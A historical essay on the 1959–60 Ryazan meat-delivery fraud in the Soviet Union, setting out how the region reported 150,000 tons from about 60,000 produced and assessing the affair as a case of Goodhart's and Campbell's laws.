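# The 1959 Ryazan meat affair as a case of Goodhart's law

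## What happened in Ryazan in 1959 and 1960?

In January 1959 Aleksei Larionov, the head of the Communist Party in Ryazan, a farming region just south-east of Moscow, pledged to triple the region's meat deliveries to the Soviet state within the year. That December he announced that Ryazan had met the pledge by delivering 150,000 tons. Larionov had killed himself by the time investigators established, late in 1960, that the region's farms had actually produced about 60,000 tons. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good guide to what it stood for once someone makes it a target. The measure in Ryazan was tons of meat delivered, which was a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the Soviet leadership's harder-to-measure goal of more food.

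### How the targets worked

*Forging Success* (Harrison 2009) describes a Soviet economy in which the Politburo set priorities, planners turned them into quotas for ministries and regions, and regional authorities divided the quotas among factories and farms. Quotas for farm produce were set by weight or volume. An official's rewards and reputation depended largely on the ratio of performance to plan. Reporting output that did not exist was common enough to have its own name, *pripiski* ("add-ons"). It was a crime because plans had the force of law.

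The party ran this machinery in the regions. A regional committee, or obkom, governed each region, and its first secretary ruled it in practice. Each district had its own first secretary, who answered to the regional one. Larionov had been Ryazan's regional first secretary since 1948. He answered to the party's Central Committee in Moscow, which had a separate Bureau for the Russian republic, and to the Presidium. Nikita Khrushchev led the Presidium, as the Politburo was then called.

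A leader who wanted more than the plan required could ask for a "socialist obligation", a public pledge by a farm, district or region to exceed its planned deliveries. Officially, such pledges were voluntary and came from below. According to *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013), which draws on transcripts of the closed party meetings held after the fraud came out, they were the main way to get a sudden, unplanned increase in meat deliveries.

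### From milk to meat

In the spring of 1957 Khrushchev announced that the USSR would overtake America in per-person output of meat, milk and butter. Zelenin (2012), in *N.S. Khrushchev's Agrarian Policy and Agriculture in the USSR*, calls the programme foolhardy. Meat was the hardest target because Soviet output would have to triple.

Ryazan seemed to have shown that tripling was possible. Milk yields on its collective farms (farms that their members worked in common and that had to sell produce to the state) had reportedly more than doubled between 1953 and 1955 and tripled by 1958, the year Ryazan became the top milk region in the country. It was also close to Moscow's food shops, and Larionov loudly supported Khrushchev's campaign to plant maize. But the milk record, which Khrushchev relied on as a precedent, was partly false. Ryazan officials told investigators in 1960 that the cheating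 had begun around 1954, with milk, and Gorlizki puts its peak in 1956–57, when the region was competing for the national title. Nobody measured how much of the milk was invented, and he thinks nobody now could.

Larionov had already made an ambitious meat pledge in February 1956, shortly after a private reception with Khrushchev. He promised 30,000 tons for the year, more than double the previous total. Official figures gave 36,800 tons, and milk production fell unexpectedly. By 1958 the meat total was 48,400 tons.

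It is doubtful that farms in this part of Russia could have raised output much further, much faster. Kometchikov (2022), in *The Tula's «Ryazan affair»*, shows how poorly equipped farms were in the neighbouring region of Tula, which ran its own meat campaign. In 1960 Tula's collective farms had one tractor for every 116 hectares of ploughland, compared with one for every 41 in the United States, and at the end of 1959 machines did 14 percent of the milking. Tula's leaders asked Moscow for money and materials, but were mostly refused. Kometchikov argues that they used the party's power to pressure people to make up for the missing machinery.

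### The pledge

The new seven-year plan set Ryazan a meat quota of 51,000 tons for 1959, or "one plan". On 30 December 1958 the regional party conference agreed to deliver one and a half plans, 75,000 tons, and Larionov telephoned Khrushchev with the news. Within days Vladimir Mylarshchikov, head of the agricultural department of the Central Committee's Russian Bureau and one of Khrushchev's most trusted agents, arrived in Ryazan to ask for "three plans", which everyone rounded to 150,000 tons. Larionov put the new figure to a meeting of the region's farm officials on 3 January 1959. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, printed it on 9 January.

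Popular accounts instead say that the tripling was Larionov's own idea, which he took to Khrushchev in October 1958. That is hard to reconcile with the conference decision of 30 December, when the region's leaders settled on half the later figure. Kometchikov says outright that Mylarshchikov imposed the pledge on Larionov. Gorlizki is slightly more cautious, saying that the request came "purportedly from Khrushchev". The evidence that Khrushchev personally named the 150,000 tons is therefore second-hand, but there is direct evidence that he took up the figure. He visited Ryazan in mid-February, about six weeks into the campaign, pinned the Order of Lenin to the region's banner and said he was "particularly pleased" with the promise. Larionov assured him that the region believed in the figure "without any hesitation".

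### The year of the three plans

Larionov had meant to declare the first plan complete in June but was almost two months late. On 1 October the region was still 25,000 tons short of the second plan. Then 26,300 tons appeared in ten days, roughly nine times the average pace of the preceding nine months, and Larionov declared the second plan complete on 13 October. Statisticians in Moscow became suspicious and sent two officials, but Larionov had them recalled.

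On 16 October, three days after the declaration, Khrushchev received a delegation from Ryazan at the Kremlin. (The date comes from Averkii Aristov, who in effect headed the Russian Bureau and was there; Gorlizki gives November in one place and October in another.) Two versions of what Khrushchev told his guests survive, and both may be accurate. In one, Larionov vowed to meet the obligation "at any price" and Khrushchev answered, "We believe you." The other comes from *Выступление заместителя председателя Бюро ЦК КПСС по РСФСР А.Б. Аристова на пленуме* (Aristov, 1961), a speech to the Ryazan regional committee after the scandal broke. Aristov recalled Khrushchev telling the visitors that if they recounted and found themselves a little short, they should say so honestly and the Central Committee would not condemn them. Aristov had good reason to protect Khrushchev, but he also reminded his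 listeners that they could have read the remark in *Pravda*, so he is unlikely to have invented it.

Larionov did not take the offer. The region no longer had the cattle for a third plan, and his deputy, the second secretary K. F. Chachin, later recalled telling him so and warning that handing over young animals would destroy the herd's reserves. Larionov replied that they had given their word. That same month he called in the district first secretaries. According to one of them, M. V. Tsyplakov, Larionov first won over two district leaders who also sat on the regional committee's bureau, then asked them in front of the others whether they would fulfil the plan, then asked the rest one by one, by name. Everyone said yes, and Larionov did not ask anyone how they would do it.

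To collect the meat, Larionov set up a "meat commission" under V. P. Zenin, the regional committee's secretary for agriculture. It could bypass the normal party channels and requisition livestock from farms and households. Its members telephoned the districts at four or six in the morning. One regional secretary recalled calls at eleven at night demanding 600 tons by nine the next day. According to a grim joke of the time, the region's leaders would hang from six hooks in the ceiling of Larionov's office if the pledge failed. An anonymous letter writer explained that nobody refused because objecting would have meant opposing the regional committee, the Central Committee and Khrushchev at once, and then losing party membership and job.

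National policy that year made it easier for officials to obtain animals from households. In August 1959 the Russian republic banned people in towns from keeping livestock. Zelenin writes that in the countryside, local officials in effect seized collective farmers' own animals for little or nothing and counted them toward the farms' meat deliveries. Khrushchev had criticised hasty mass buying of farmers' cows in his speech in Ryazan that February, but this made little difference.

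On 16 December 1959 the region announced that it had fulfilled the third plan. National newspapers led with "Riazan's Victory", and publishers put out brochures on the achievement in the languages of the other socialist states. But the commission was still at work. F. S. Ponomarev, who ran Skopin district, remembered the worst of the requisitioning as lasting from 7 to 22 December. By his account, the districts were still getting the calls six days after the announcement.

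Before the end of 1959, Larionov became a Hero of Socialist Labour, one of the highest Soviet honours. He also pledged 200,000 tons for 1960, nearly four times the 1959 quota. (Some accounts say 180,000, and Kometchikov gives a range of 180,000 to 200,000, but Aristov said 200,000 when speaking to the people who had made the pledge.) The head of the regional KGB later called the pledge the fantasy of a drunkard.

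### The collapse

The remark had some basis. According to Gorlizki, Larionov was drinking heavily in 1960, and either stayed away from the office or was incapable by early afternoon. By midsummer the reports of fraud reaching Moscow had become hard to suppress. Around 13 September Petr Pospelov, a member of the Russian Bureau, telephoned to arrange Larionov's removal. Two days later seven party officials drove to a wood outside the city to discuss a secret appeal to the Central Committee on his behalf, but after much hesitation they dropped the idea.

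Larionov killed himself on 22 September 1960. *Pravda's* obituary two days later gave the same date but attributed the death to a serious illness. Gorlizki and Kometchikov both call it a suicide, and *Pravda* had an obvious motive to conceal one, since the regime had held Larionov up as a model to the whole country nine months earlier. Popular accounts sometimes date the suicide to 10 October, but the obituary had already appeared by then. Thousands of people came to the funeral, stopping traffic in Ryazan.

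In October Khrushchev sent the Presidium a note on the affair, and a commission went to Ryazan to check the 1959 figures. It found that the farms had produced about 60,000 tons, and that purchases elsewhere, animals that had never left the farms and fictitious receipts made up the rest of the reported total. The Russian Bureau questioned the region's leaders on 2 and 3 December. Dmitrii Polianskii, a full member of the Presidium, acknowledged there that Ryazan had not fulfilled a second plan, let alone a third. But the official line, which Aristov gave the regional committee on 6 January 1961, was that delivering twice the plan had been a genuine feat and that the deception began only with the third plan. The distinction mattered in Moscow because the second plan was the one Khrushchev had celebrated at the Kremlin.

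### What it did to the region

The campaign left Ryazan's collective farms with almost 350 million rubles of debt and led to what Gorlizki calls the "futile slaughter of hundreds of thousands of cattle". Two widely repeated, more dramatic figures should be treated with caution: that meat output fell to 30,000 tons in 1960, and that the herd shrank by 65 percent from its 1958 level.

Aristov reported that 168,000 tons of livestock were delivered over 1959 and the first eleven months of 1960, against the 350,000 tons pledged for the two years. Subtracting the 102,000 tons he credited to 1959 leaves 66,000 for 1960, which he rounded down to 60,000, twice the popular figure of 30,000. The two figures may differ because Aristov was counting the live weight of cattle. Kometchikov notes that in Tula a quota of 54,000 tons of cattle came to 27,000 tons of meat, so 60,000 tons of cattle could be 30,000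 tons of meat. This is a guess, but if it is right, comparing the 30,000 tons with the 150,000 reported for 1959 sets meat against live weight and greatly exaggerates the fall.

By Aristov's numbers, 1960 deliveries were close to what the farms had actually produced in 1959. But he was trying to encourage his audience, and he did not mention how much of the 1960 meat the region had again bought elsewhere, so his total does not prove that the herds had recovered. Neither Gorlizki nor Kometchikov gives the 65 percent figure, so it is best treated as unverified.

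Other parts of the region's farming were certainly in trouble. Kometchikov reports that Ryazan missed its delivery plan for every kind of produce. Aristov called its grain yields shameful. They reached 800 kilograms a hectare at best, while the Soviet average for 1959–64 was 1,040. He blamed the poor feed supply on a dry spring and early summer. Popular accounts blame collective farmers who refused to work after losing their own animals, but Aristov was unlikely to say that in a speech.

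### What it did to Soviet politics

The punishments in Ryazan were mild. On 4 January 1961 the Russian Bureau expelled Chachin, Zenin and G. P. Shval'b, the head of the region's meat and dairy industry, from the party and reprimanded others. Gorlizki counts five expulsions of leading officials in all and no prosecutions. Aristov told the regional committee that the expelled men should get jobs and could earn readmission.

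A secret government decree of July 1946 had already outlawed false reporting, and Harrison found that over four months that winter the courts convicted 242 of 249 defendants and sentenced four of them to death. By 1960 the leadership was no longer willing to punish false reporting so harshly. So many Ryazan officials had taken part that removing them all would have required a mass purge. When the Presidium discussed livestock fraud across the Russian republic in October 1960, some members found the proposed appeals to stop the deception too soft, but the Bureau's resolution of 1 November went no further than those appeals. Enforcement was weak in 1961 even in neighbouring Tula. Kometchikov shows that in May Tula's regional committee ordered an end to misreported cattle numbers but punished nobody. Only in October did it condemn the practice of keeping one set of reports for local use and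 another for Moscow.

Khrushchev attacked the pledges at a Central Committee meeting in January 1961, arguing that taking on obligations that could not be met was "the real deception of the party and of the people". He said little about who had asked Ryazan for 150,000 tons.

Khrushchev also approved investigations in other regions, which set off what Gorlizki describes as the largest purge of regional first secretaries of the post-Stalin era. In the belt of central Russia that includes Ryazan and Tula, ten first secretaries lost their posts in 1960 and 1961, many for false reporting or mismanaging agriculture. Most district leaders kept theirs. Tula's first secretary, who had followed Ryazan's example and pledged to fulfill the 1960 meat plan three times over, delivered 42 percent of what he had promised. He then became ambassador to Mongolia. Aristov and Pospelov also lost their positions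 in Moscow.

Khrushchev stayed in power for four years after the affair. When his colleagues deposed him in October 1964, Leonid Brezhnev, who succeeded him, told him that Ryazan had been his fault. Mikhail Suslov, another leader of the coup, reminded the meeting that Khrushchev had praised Larionov, whom Suslov called a "window-dresser".

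## How did Ryazan report 150,000 tons when it had produced about 60,000?

The commission that investigated Ryazan in late 1960 broke the reported total into parts, which in Gorlizki's account add up to exactly 150,000 tons.

| Part of the total | Tons | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Ryazan's own farms | about 62,500 | Lawful |
| Meat and livestock bought from others | 39,500 | Lawful |
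| *Subtotal: the "two plans"* | *102,000* | |
| Held-back cattle | 31,200 | Permitted within limits, but abused |
| Non-goods transactions | 16,800 | Fraud |
| **Total** | **150,000** | |

Subtracting the purchases from the 102,000 tons leaves the farms' own output, which officials rounded to 60,000. Konyshev's *«To Catch Up and Overtake …»* (2014) also gives 102,000 tons as the amount that actually reached the state. Kometchikov puts it at 100,600, which leaves the parts 1,400 tons short of the total. The parts add up exactly in Gorlizki's version, possibly because the commission calculated one of them by subtraction. In either version, only about 40 percent of the reported meat came from Ryazan's farms.

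Ryazan's output of about 60,000 tons was 24 percent above the 1958 total of 48,400 tons and 18 percent above the quota of 51,000. Tripling the 1958 total would have required a rise of 200 percent. The comparison with 1958 is rough, because the region had been padding its farm figures for years and nobody seems to have audited that year's total.

### Bought meat

Ryazan's agents toured neighbouring regions buying livestock and meat, and some bought from Moscow's markets and shops. The region then delivered these purchases as its own production. This was lawful, and the purchases went through the ordinary accounts, so the people involved ran little risk. Other regions did the same. Kometchikov cites a complaint from a Tula state farm whose managers bought pigs in Penza and Bashkiria and grown ducks in Voronezh, delivered them to the state, and left the farm with a huge loss.

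Sushkov (2003), in *On the Responsibility of the Top Soviet Leadership for the So-Called "Ryazan Affair"*, quotes the pledge that *Pravda* printed in January 1959. Ryazan promised to raise meat *production* on its collective and state farms 3.8 times and to *deliver* 150,000 tons. Buying meat elsewhere could help only with deliveries. It moved meat from one region's total to another's, and meat bought from a state shop in Moscow had presumably already been counted as another region's delivery. G. P. Bobkov, the head of Ryazan's regional government, admitted in May 1960 that the purchases "do not lead to a net increase in the overall amount of food".

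According to Kometchikov, some of the meat was bought from people living in the Ryazan region. The 60,000-ton figure covers only the collective and state farms, so the region as a whole produced somewhat more.

The commission estimated that the 39,500 tons had cost 237 million rubles, or 6 rubles a kilogram. Meat at Tula's market cost 25 rubles or more in December 1960, during a shortage in the city. Even allowing for the shortage, the difference suggests that most of the tonnage was livestock bought by live weight and that little of it came from the Moscow shops.

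Two other sums often appear alongside the 237 million. Polianskii said in December 1960 that the region had wasted 300 million rubles of state money on the roughly 40,000 tons it had not produced. It is not clear why his figure is higher. The other sum, almost 350 million rubles, is the debt the affair left on the collective farms. Kometchikov notes that State Bank loans paid for part of the purchases, so the debt probably includes some of their cost. Adding the three sums would count the same rubles more than once.

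The purchases also made the official line about two genuine plans misleading. The state had received two plans' worth of meat, but Ryazan had not produced it. Aristov heard Polianskii admit this at the Russian Bureau's December meeting, yet a week later Aristov put the official line in a note to the Presidium. Sushkov found that the leadership made 600 copies of the note for party secretaries across the country. In May 1961 the Central Committee still blamed the "third plan" in a confidential letter to party organisations, which survives in English as the CIA's *CC/CPSU Letter and Accompanying Resolution Concerning the Eradication of Fraud, Deception* (1961).

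### Held-back cattle

In August 1959 the government of the Russian republic let farms have underfed cattle weighed, count that weight as delivered under the 1959 plan, and then keep the animals (*perederzhka*) to fatten for later slaughter. Only the weight they gained afterwards was supposed to count toward the next year's plan.

Suppose a bullock weighed 200 kilograms in December 1959 and 300 when it went to slaughter in 1960. The farm should have reported 200 kilograms for 1959 and 100 for 1960. If it had instead reported the full 300 for 1960, it would have claimed a total of 500 kilograms of meat from a 300-kilogram animal. The commission found cases of farms counting an animal's whole weight twice, and cases of farms reporting cattle that did not exist.

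Accounts differ on how much of this Moscow had allowed. Aristov said that Ryazan had permission to hold back 10,000 tons, on state farms only, but had claimed 31,000 tons and used collective farms as well. Zenin, who ran the meat commission, said that Polianskii had cleared the request with Khrushchev and that the region had received permission for the full 31,200. Both men had reasons to slant their accounts, since Zenin was facing punishment and Aristov was protecting Khrushchev. In either case, the permission applied only to real cattle kept on farms.

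Some of the held-back cattle probably existed. The commission described a mixture of real and nonexistent animals, although Aristov spoke as though none of the 31,000 tons had existed. In the early summer of 1960, Larionov wrote to Zenin that he was worried about "the 20,000 tons we owe" on held-back cattle. If his figure was right, the region had already delivered about 11,000 of the 31,000 tons, though it may have used other animals. Aristov confirmed that some of the meat delivered in 1960 went to cover the 1959 shortfall.

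### Paper meat

Non-goods transactions were sales and deliveries that existed only on receipts. They grew out of another lawful concession. A region that exceeded its plan could keep half of the surplus to feed local people, usually by selling it through the consumer cooperatives that ran village shops. In Ryazan most of this meat went back to the farms. An imaginary batch of ten tons of cattle shows how the total grew:

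1. A collective farm delivers the batch to the state procurement agency and gets a receipt. The region's total rises by ten tons.
2. The agency sells the batch to the district cooperative as meat for local people.
3. The cooperative sells it back to the farm.
4. The farm delivers it to the agency again and gets a second receipt. The region's total is now twenty tons, but there are still only ten tons of cattle.

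Another round would make it thirty. Only the receipts mattered, so the cattle did not have to move, and if the receipts were false, no cattle had to exist. Aristov told the regional committee that nobody in the villages had bought a single kilogram of this meat.

The allowance also grew as Ryazan overstated its deliveries, so it could send more meat around the loop. With a plan of about 50,000 tons, a region claiming 150,000 had a reported surplus of 100,000 and could release half of it for "local supply".

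This was fraud, and it needed farms, procurement agencies, cooperatives, shops and accounting offices to take part. Shval'b, the region's meat and dairy chief, testified that he had heard Zenin order it. He also mentioned a regional committee decision to pass about 8,000 tons to the cooperatives for "reprocessing" and "local requirements".

Similar schemes turned up elsewhere. The Central Committee's letter of May 1961 describes three collective farms in Rovno district, in Ukraine, whose chairmen sold the same 250 non-existent cattle to one another in a circle, so that each farm's herd grew by 250 on paper.

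Investigators worked out how much paper meat each Ryazan district had reported. Gorlizki lists the five with the most:

| District | Meat reported for 1959 (tons) | Paper meat (tons) | Paper share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo | 10,090 | 2,129 | 21% |
| Spassk | 8,023 | 1,800 | 22% |
| Shilovo | 7,471 | 1,035 | 14% |
| Ryazan (rural district) | 9,041 | 766 | 8% |
| Skopin | 6,521 | 613 | 9% |

These five districts account for 6,343 tons, or 38 percent of the paper meat the commission found. But paper meat alone cannot explain their results. Sasovo's first secretary boasted that his district had increased its deliveries from 2,700 tons in 1958 to more than 10,000 in 1959. Without the 2,129 paper tons, Sasovo would still have nearly tripled its deliveries in a year when the region's farms as a whole managed a rise of about a quarter. Purchases and held-back cattle must have supplied much of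 the difference, unless the investigators missed some of the false receipts.

Gorlizki thinks 16,800 tons is probably too low a figure for the region's paper meat. The categories also overlap, because an invented cow on the list of held-back cattle was paper meat too.

### Slaughtering the herd

The region also delivered young and breeding animals that its farms needed for later years. The commission did not list these separately in its sum because the meat was real, and animals from Ryazan's own farms are already included in the 60,000 tons.

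Slaughtering breeding cows raises meat deliveries for one year but lowers them afterward. In a simplified example, a farm has 500 cows that bear 400 calves a year. Ignoring deaths, it can send 400 animals to slaughter every year and keep its herd the same size, with some calves replacing old cows that are slaughtered. If the farm also sends 250 of its breeding cows one year, it delivers 650 animals, a rise of 63 percent. The remaining 250 cows bear about 200 calves a year, so from then on the farm can deliver only about 200 animals a year without shrinking the herd further.

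| | Steady herd | Half the cows sent in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 400 | 650 |
| Year 2 | 400 | 200 |
| Year 3 | 400 | 200 |
| Three-year total | 1,200 | 1,050 |

The farm is still ahead after two years, by 850 animals to 800, and falls behind in the third. Rebuilding the herd would cut deliveries further, since the farm would have to keep heifers it could otherwise send. Slaughtering young animals also reduces later deliveries, because a farm that sends a calf at 100 kilograms gives up the 200 kilograms the calf might have gained by the following year.

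Nobody seems to have counted how many breeding animals Ryazan slaughtered. The best evidence that it slaughtered any is Chachin's warning to Larionov about the herd's reserves. More is known about neighbouring Tula, where Kometchikov found that many farms gave up their core herds in 1960. The collective farms' common capital fell by almost a third in a year. Many of the animals were so underweight that almost none of the meat was fit for shops or the state reserve, so it went to canteens and processing plants.

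Konyshev reports that in the first quarter of 1959, before the autumn rush, 45 percent of the cattle delivered by collective farms across the Russian republic were substandard, but they still counted toward the plan. So even the 24 percent rise in Ryazan's real output does not show that its farms had become more productive, since some of the meat was taken from later years' production.

### Why the checks failed

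Moscow had evidence of fraud within months of the pledge. In the spring of 1959, inspectors from the Ministry of Agriculture checked eleven state farms in the region and found deception at all of them. Their findings contradict Aristov's claim that the cheating began with the third plan, even though he described the inspection in the same speech.

Statistical and finance officials then noticed that the region's meat-processing plant had issued receipts to many collective farms on a single day. They took one receipt to the farm named on it and asked the chairman whether he had delivered the meat. He said he had not and did not know where the receipt had come from. Other receipts were also false. Larionov, Chachin and Zenin went to Moscow to lobby against the investigation, and it stopped.

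On 11 May four heads of Central Committee departments sent the Presidium a note warning of illegal procurement practices, which they said were especially bad in Ryazan. One of them, Vladimir Semichastny, later recalled that the Central Committee secretary for agriculture was furious that they were discrediting a region the leadership was trying to promote. Khrushchev took the note more calmly. Aristov asked for proposals, but according to Sushkov, the matter went no further. Semichastny and another signatory were moved to posts outside Moscow. Sushkov sees the note as proof that Khrushchev knew about the violations in the first half of 1959, though it does not show that he knew their scale.

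N. Rozov, the deputy head of the Russian republic's statistical administration, had sent the two officials whom Larionov got recalled in October. They set out on the 15th, the day before the Kremlin reception. Zenin telephoned Rozov's office to protest, and Larionov then demanded more forcefully that they be recalled.

The Central Committee forwarded complaints from inside the region to the regional committee to investigate, and the regional committee replied that they were slander. Larionov had the KGB trace those who wrote anonymous letters, and some of the people who complained lost their jobs or their party membership.

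Aleksei Evtiukhin, an instructor in the procurement office of Skopin district, wrote to Khrushchev and to the party's disciplinary body on 8 April 1960. He asked where the meat was and described a fraud in which village shops bought and sold meat on paper while accountants went back and forth to the state bank. In three or four days, he wrote, the farms had fulfilled their plan and the shops had recorded more than a million rubles in sales and 160,000 in profit.

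Ponomarev, the district's first secretary, called a meeting of 43 people on 13 May. Thirteen speakers, supplied with confidential information about Evtiukhin's past, called him a drunkard and a degenerate and demanded that the party expel him. Ponomarev also collected more than 60 signatures from local dignitaries who denied the allegations. Evtiukhin backed down. When Central Committee investigators later summoned Ponomarev to Moscow, he assured them that the cattle existed.

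Aristov told the regional committee about a very similar denial, also with about 60 signatures, but placed it in Sapozhok district. He may have confused the two districts, or there may have been two petitions, since Sushkov says that Ryazan answered several complaints with statements signed by dozens of officials. Aristov said the signatories included the district's party secretaries, the head of its government and the chairmen of its collective farms. He asked how Moscow could have disbelieved so many comrades, but many of them ran the farms and offices whose deliveries were in question.

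## Does Goodhart's law explain the affair?

Goodhart's law explains fairly well why Ryazan's reported meat tonnage stopped reflecting the food supply, but not why Ryazan fabricated so much more of its total than other regions under similar pressure. How well the law explains the affair also depends on which version of it one means.

### Three versions

In 1975, Charles Goodhart wrote about British attempts to control the money supply and proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity is real but depends on the institutions of its time. In the Ryazan case, the regularity was that a region delivering more meat had usually raised more. Years of padding had weakened that link before 1959.

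The popular version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities. Her version applies to any measure that people stop being able to trust and does not require a statistical relationship.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar idea independently, in a 1976 paper reprinted as Campbell (2011). He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and that it will also tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was police departments judged by the share of crimes they solved. Some officers left complaints unrecorded until they had solved them, which corrupted the indicator. Others offered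 burglars lighter sentences for confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some they had probably not committed, which corrupted the justice process.

The three versions describe a broken statistical link, a spoiled measure and a corrupted process. Ryazan had all three, but Campbell's law fits it most closely. Reporting meat that existed only on paper corrupted the indicator, and slaughtering breeding animals damaged the farming that the indicator was supposed to track.

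### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide these failures by mechanism:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect proxy also favours whatever has the largest errors.
- Extremal: pushing the proxy to extreme values leads into conditions where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: the person in charge intervenes in a way that breaks the link between proxy and goal.
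- Adversarial: other people, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy.

The adversarial variant includes the "cobra effect", named after a possibly untrue story in which the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the reward adds the regulator's metric to the agent's existing goals. The agent then looks for a way to raise the metric by changing something the regulator had overlooked or assumed would stay constant.

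Applying these categories to Ryazan is a matter of interpretation, since the historians do not use them. Gorlizki sorts the deceptions by how much legal risk they carried, and Harrison sorts Soviet frauds by how managers protected themselves from exposure.

| Tactic | Effect on the count | Effect on the food supply | Closest variant | Check that would have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughtering young and breeding animals | Rose once, with real meat | More meat now, less later | Extremal | A herd census by age and sex |
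| Buying meat elsewhere | Rose in Ryazan | Little or no national gain | Adversarial (cobra effect) | A national total, compared with regional output |
| Held-back cattle | Rose before slaughter, sometimes twice for one animal | No meat yet, or none at all | Causal, then adversarial | Physical inspection of the animals, repeated at slaughter |
| Paper meat | Rose with each false receipt | None | Adversarial | Physical inspection of the meat or cattle behind the receipts |

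The slaughter fits the extremal variant because deliveries are a reasonable guide to a farm's productivity only while the farm replaces the animals it sends. The held-back cattle are harder to classify. The government weakened the link between deliveries and meat by permitting farms to hold cattle back, which is close to the causal variant, but the farms' abuse of that permission was adversarial.

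Khrushchev's choice of Ryazan was mainly regressional, though none of the tactics was. He picked the region partly for its milk record. If reported milk is true milk plus an error, the region with the highest reported figure is likely to have a large error as well as high production. Much of the error in Ryazan was deliberate, so he was also choosing a region with practice at padding its figures.

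The checks in the table would have worked only if independent people had carried them out. Kometchikov reports that inspectors who sampled cattle records in Tula in March 1961 found hundreds of concealed animals, understated deaths and inflated milk yields. A herd census compiled from such records would have been little better than the meat receipts. Harrison notes that published Soviet meat output was slightly lower in 1960 and 1961 than in 1959. This drop was a warning sign, but it came after the herds and the money had gone.

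The most dishonest tactic was not necessarily the most harmful. Harrison argues that if Larionov had "slaughtered more and cheated less", consumers would have suffered a greater disaster. That is probably right about cattle, but false receipts did harm too. Harrison describes a fraud in Ovruch, in Ukraine, in which farms "sold" the state 2,000 tons of potatoes at 340 rubles a ton and promised to deliver them in the spring. When they failed to deliver, the farms had to buy the potatoes back on paper at 700 rubles a ton, and lost 720,000 rubles.

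### Was it simply fraud?

One objection is that forgery can be explained without Goodhart's law. The law usually concerns people who pursue a measure too hard, while an accountant who writes a receipt for a nonexistent cow is simply lying.

But about 45 percent of the difference between the reported total and the output of Ryazan's own farms came from purchases, which were lawful.

Fraud can also be a form of optimization. In Harrison's model, a manager must report that the quota has been met and can do so by producing, deceiving or both. Each gets harder as the manager does more of it. The easiest choice is to increase both until one more ton is equally hard to produce or to fake, so complete honesty is never the best strategy.

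As a hypothetical example, suppose the cost of producing one more ton equals the number of tons already produced, and the cost of inventing one more is twice the number already invented. A manager with a quota of 30 tons does best by producing 20 and inventing 10, because another ton of either would then cost 20. If the quota triples to 90, the best mix is 60 produced and 30 invented. But if the farm can produce only 25 tons, the manager has to invent the other 65.

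In practice, false accounting was usually punished lightly. Harrison studied 88 cases that the party's own investigators upheld between 1943 and 1962. In about four in five, the penalty was a transfer to another post or something milder, and the severity of the penalty had no measurable relation to the size of the fraud.

This answers the objection, but it also makes the law less specific. Campbell's law and the adversarial variant predict forged receipts, while Goodhart's original 1975 sentence does not, so the fraud is better evidence for the first two.

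### Was the target simply impossible?

Ryazan could not have honestly tripled its output in a year, so arguably the problem was that the target was too high, not that deliveries were a bad measure. With a pledge of 55,000 tons, deliveries might have remained a reasonable guide to production.

The size of the pledge probably explains most of the gap's size. In the numerical example above, most of the extra quota is met by deception because production is limited.

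But an impossible target does not always lead officials to report success. Tula pledged to double its meat output in 1959. In January 1960 its first secretary, A. I. Khvorostukhin, told the region's party activists that it had met only 73 percent of its meat pledge, although sales to the state had risen 32 percent in a year. Tula then pledged 147,000 tons for 1960, close to Ryazan's three plans, and recorded 62,500, close to the real output of Ryazan's farms. Tula's officials would have found it harder to lie about the 1960 result, because investigators were already in Ryazan by the end of that year. But Khvorostukhin admitted the 1959 shortfall while the newspapers were still celebrating Larionov.

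Ryazan also cheated on targets it could nearly reach. N. M. Pakhomov, the head of the party in the city of Ryazan, recalled his first telephone call from Zenin after Zenin became the region's agriculture secretary in June 1954. Zenin told him to add three days of July's production to June's because the region had not yet fulfilled its half-year plan. Harrison's cases suggest that this was ordinary behaviour. In the 29 party investigations that give a percentage, the invented part averaged 22 percent of the plan. Managers who lied also tended to claim little more than the target. In 16 cases that record the claimed result, the median was 100.9 percent of plan.

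### Did Khrushchev just want the announcement?

The most difficult objection is that Khrushchev partly wanted the number itself. He was publicly competing with the United States, and "Riazan's Victory" was useful to him whether or not the meat existed. According to one district secretary, Larionov told small meetings that the third plan mattered to Khrushchev personally and to Soviet foreign and domestic policy. If the goal was a headline, reporting 150,000 tons was enough to achieve it, and there was no gap between the measure and the goal.

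Campbell describes a similar defence from an American experiment in Texarkana, where schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They told critics that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that test. Most people still thought it was a scandal, because everyone understood what the scores were for.

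The same reply only partly works for Ryazan. Khrushchev had promised Soviet citizens more meat, and the announcement was valuable because it suggested that the meat was coming. It lost that value when the meat did not arrive. But the announcement served his purposes for most of a year, and his government went on defending the second plan even after investigators had shown it to be false. Manheim (2018), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, points out that Goodhart and Campbell both assumed a coherent goal behind the metric, and that some goals are not coherent. Khrushchev wanted both food and a propaganda victory, but in 1959 he could have only the victory. Goodhart's law describes how the figure failed as a measure of food, but it does little to explain the behavior of a leader who had reasons not to check it.

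### Why did Kirov lie less?

If pressure to meet a target were enough to explain the fraud, other regions under the same pressure should have lied as much. Gorlizki tests this by comparing Ryazan with Kirov, a farming region north-east of Moscow that also supplied the capital. The two competed throughout 1959. Kirov won the Russian government's Red Banner for agriculture in the second quarter, and Ryazan won it in the third, after declaring its second plan complete. Kirov's first secretary, Aleksandr Pcheliakov, was if anything a harsher boss than Larionov.

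Kirov delivered about 97,000 tons of meat in 1959, including about 37,000 tons it had bought. Both figures are very close to Ryazan's real deliveries and purchases, so the two regions used the safe, lawful method of buying meat to almost the same extent. But only Ryazan added a third plan, and it used the riskier methods much more. Kirov reported 3,100 tons of held-back cattle, a tenth of Ryazan's figure, and less than 1,000 tons of meat that existed only on paper, against Ryazan's 16,800.

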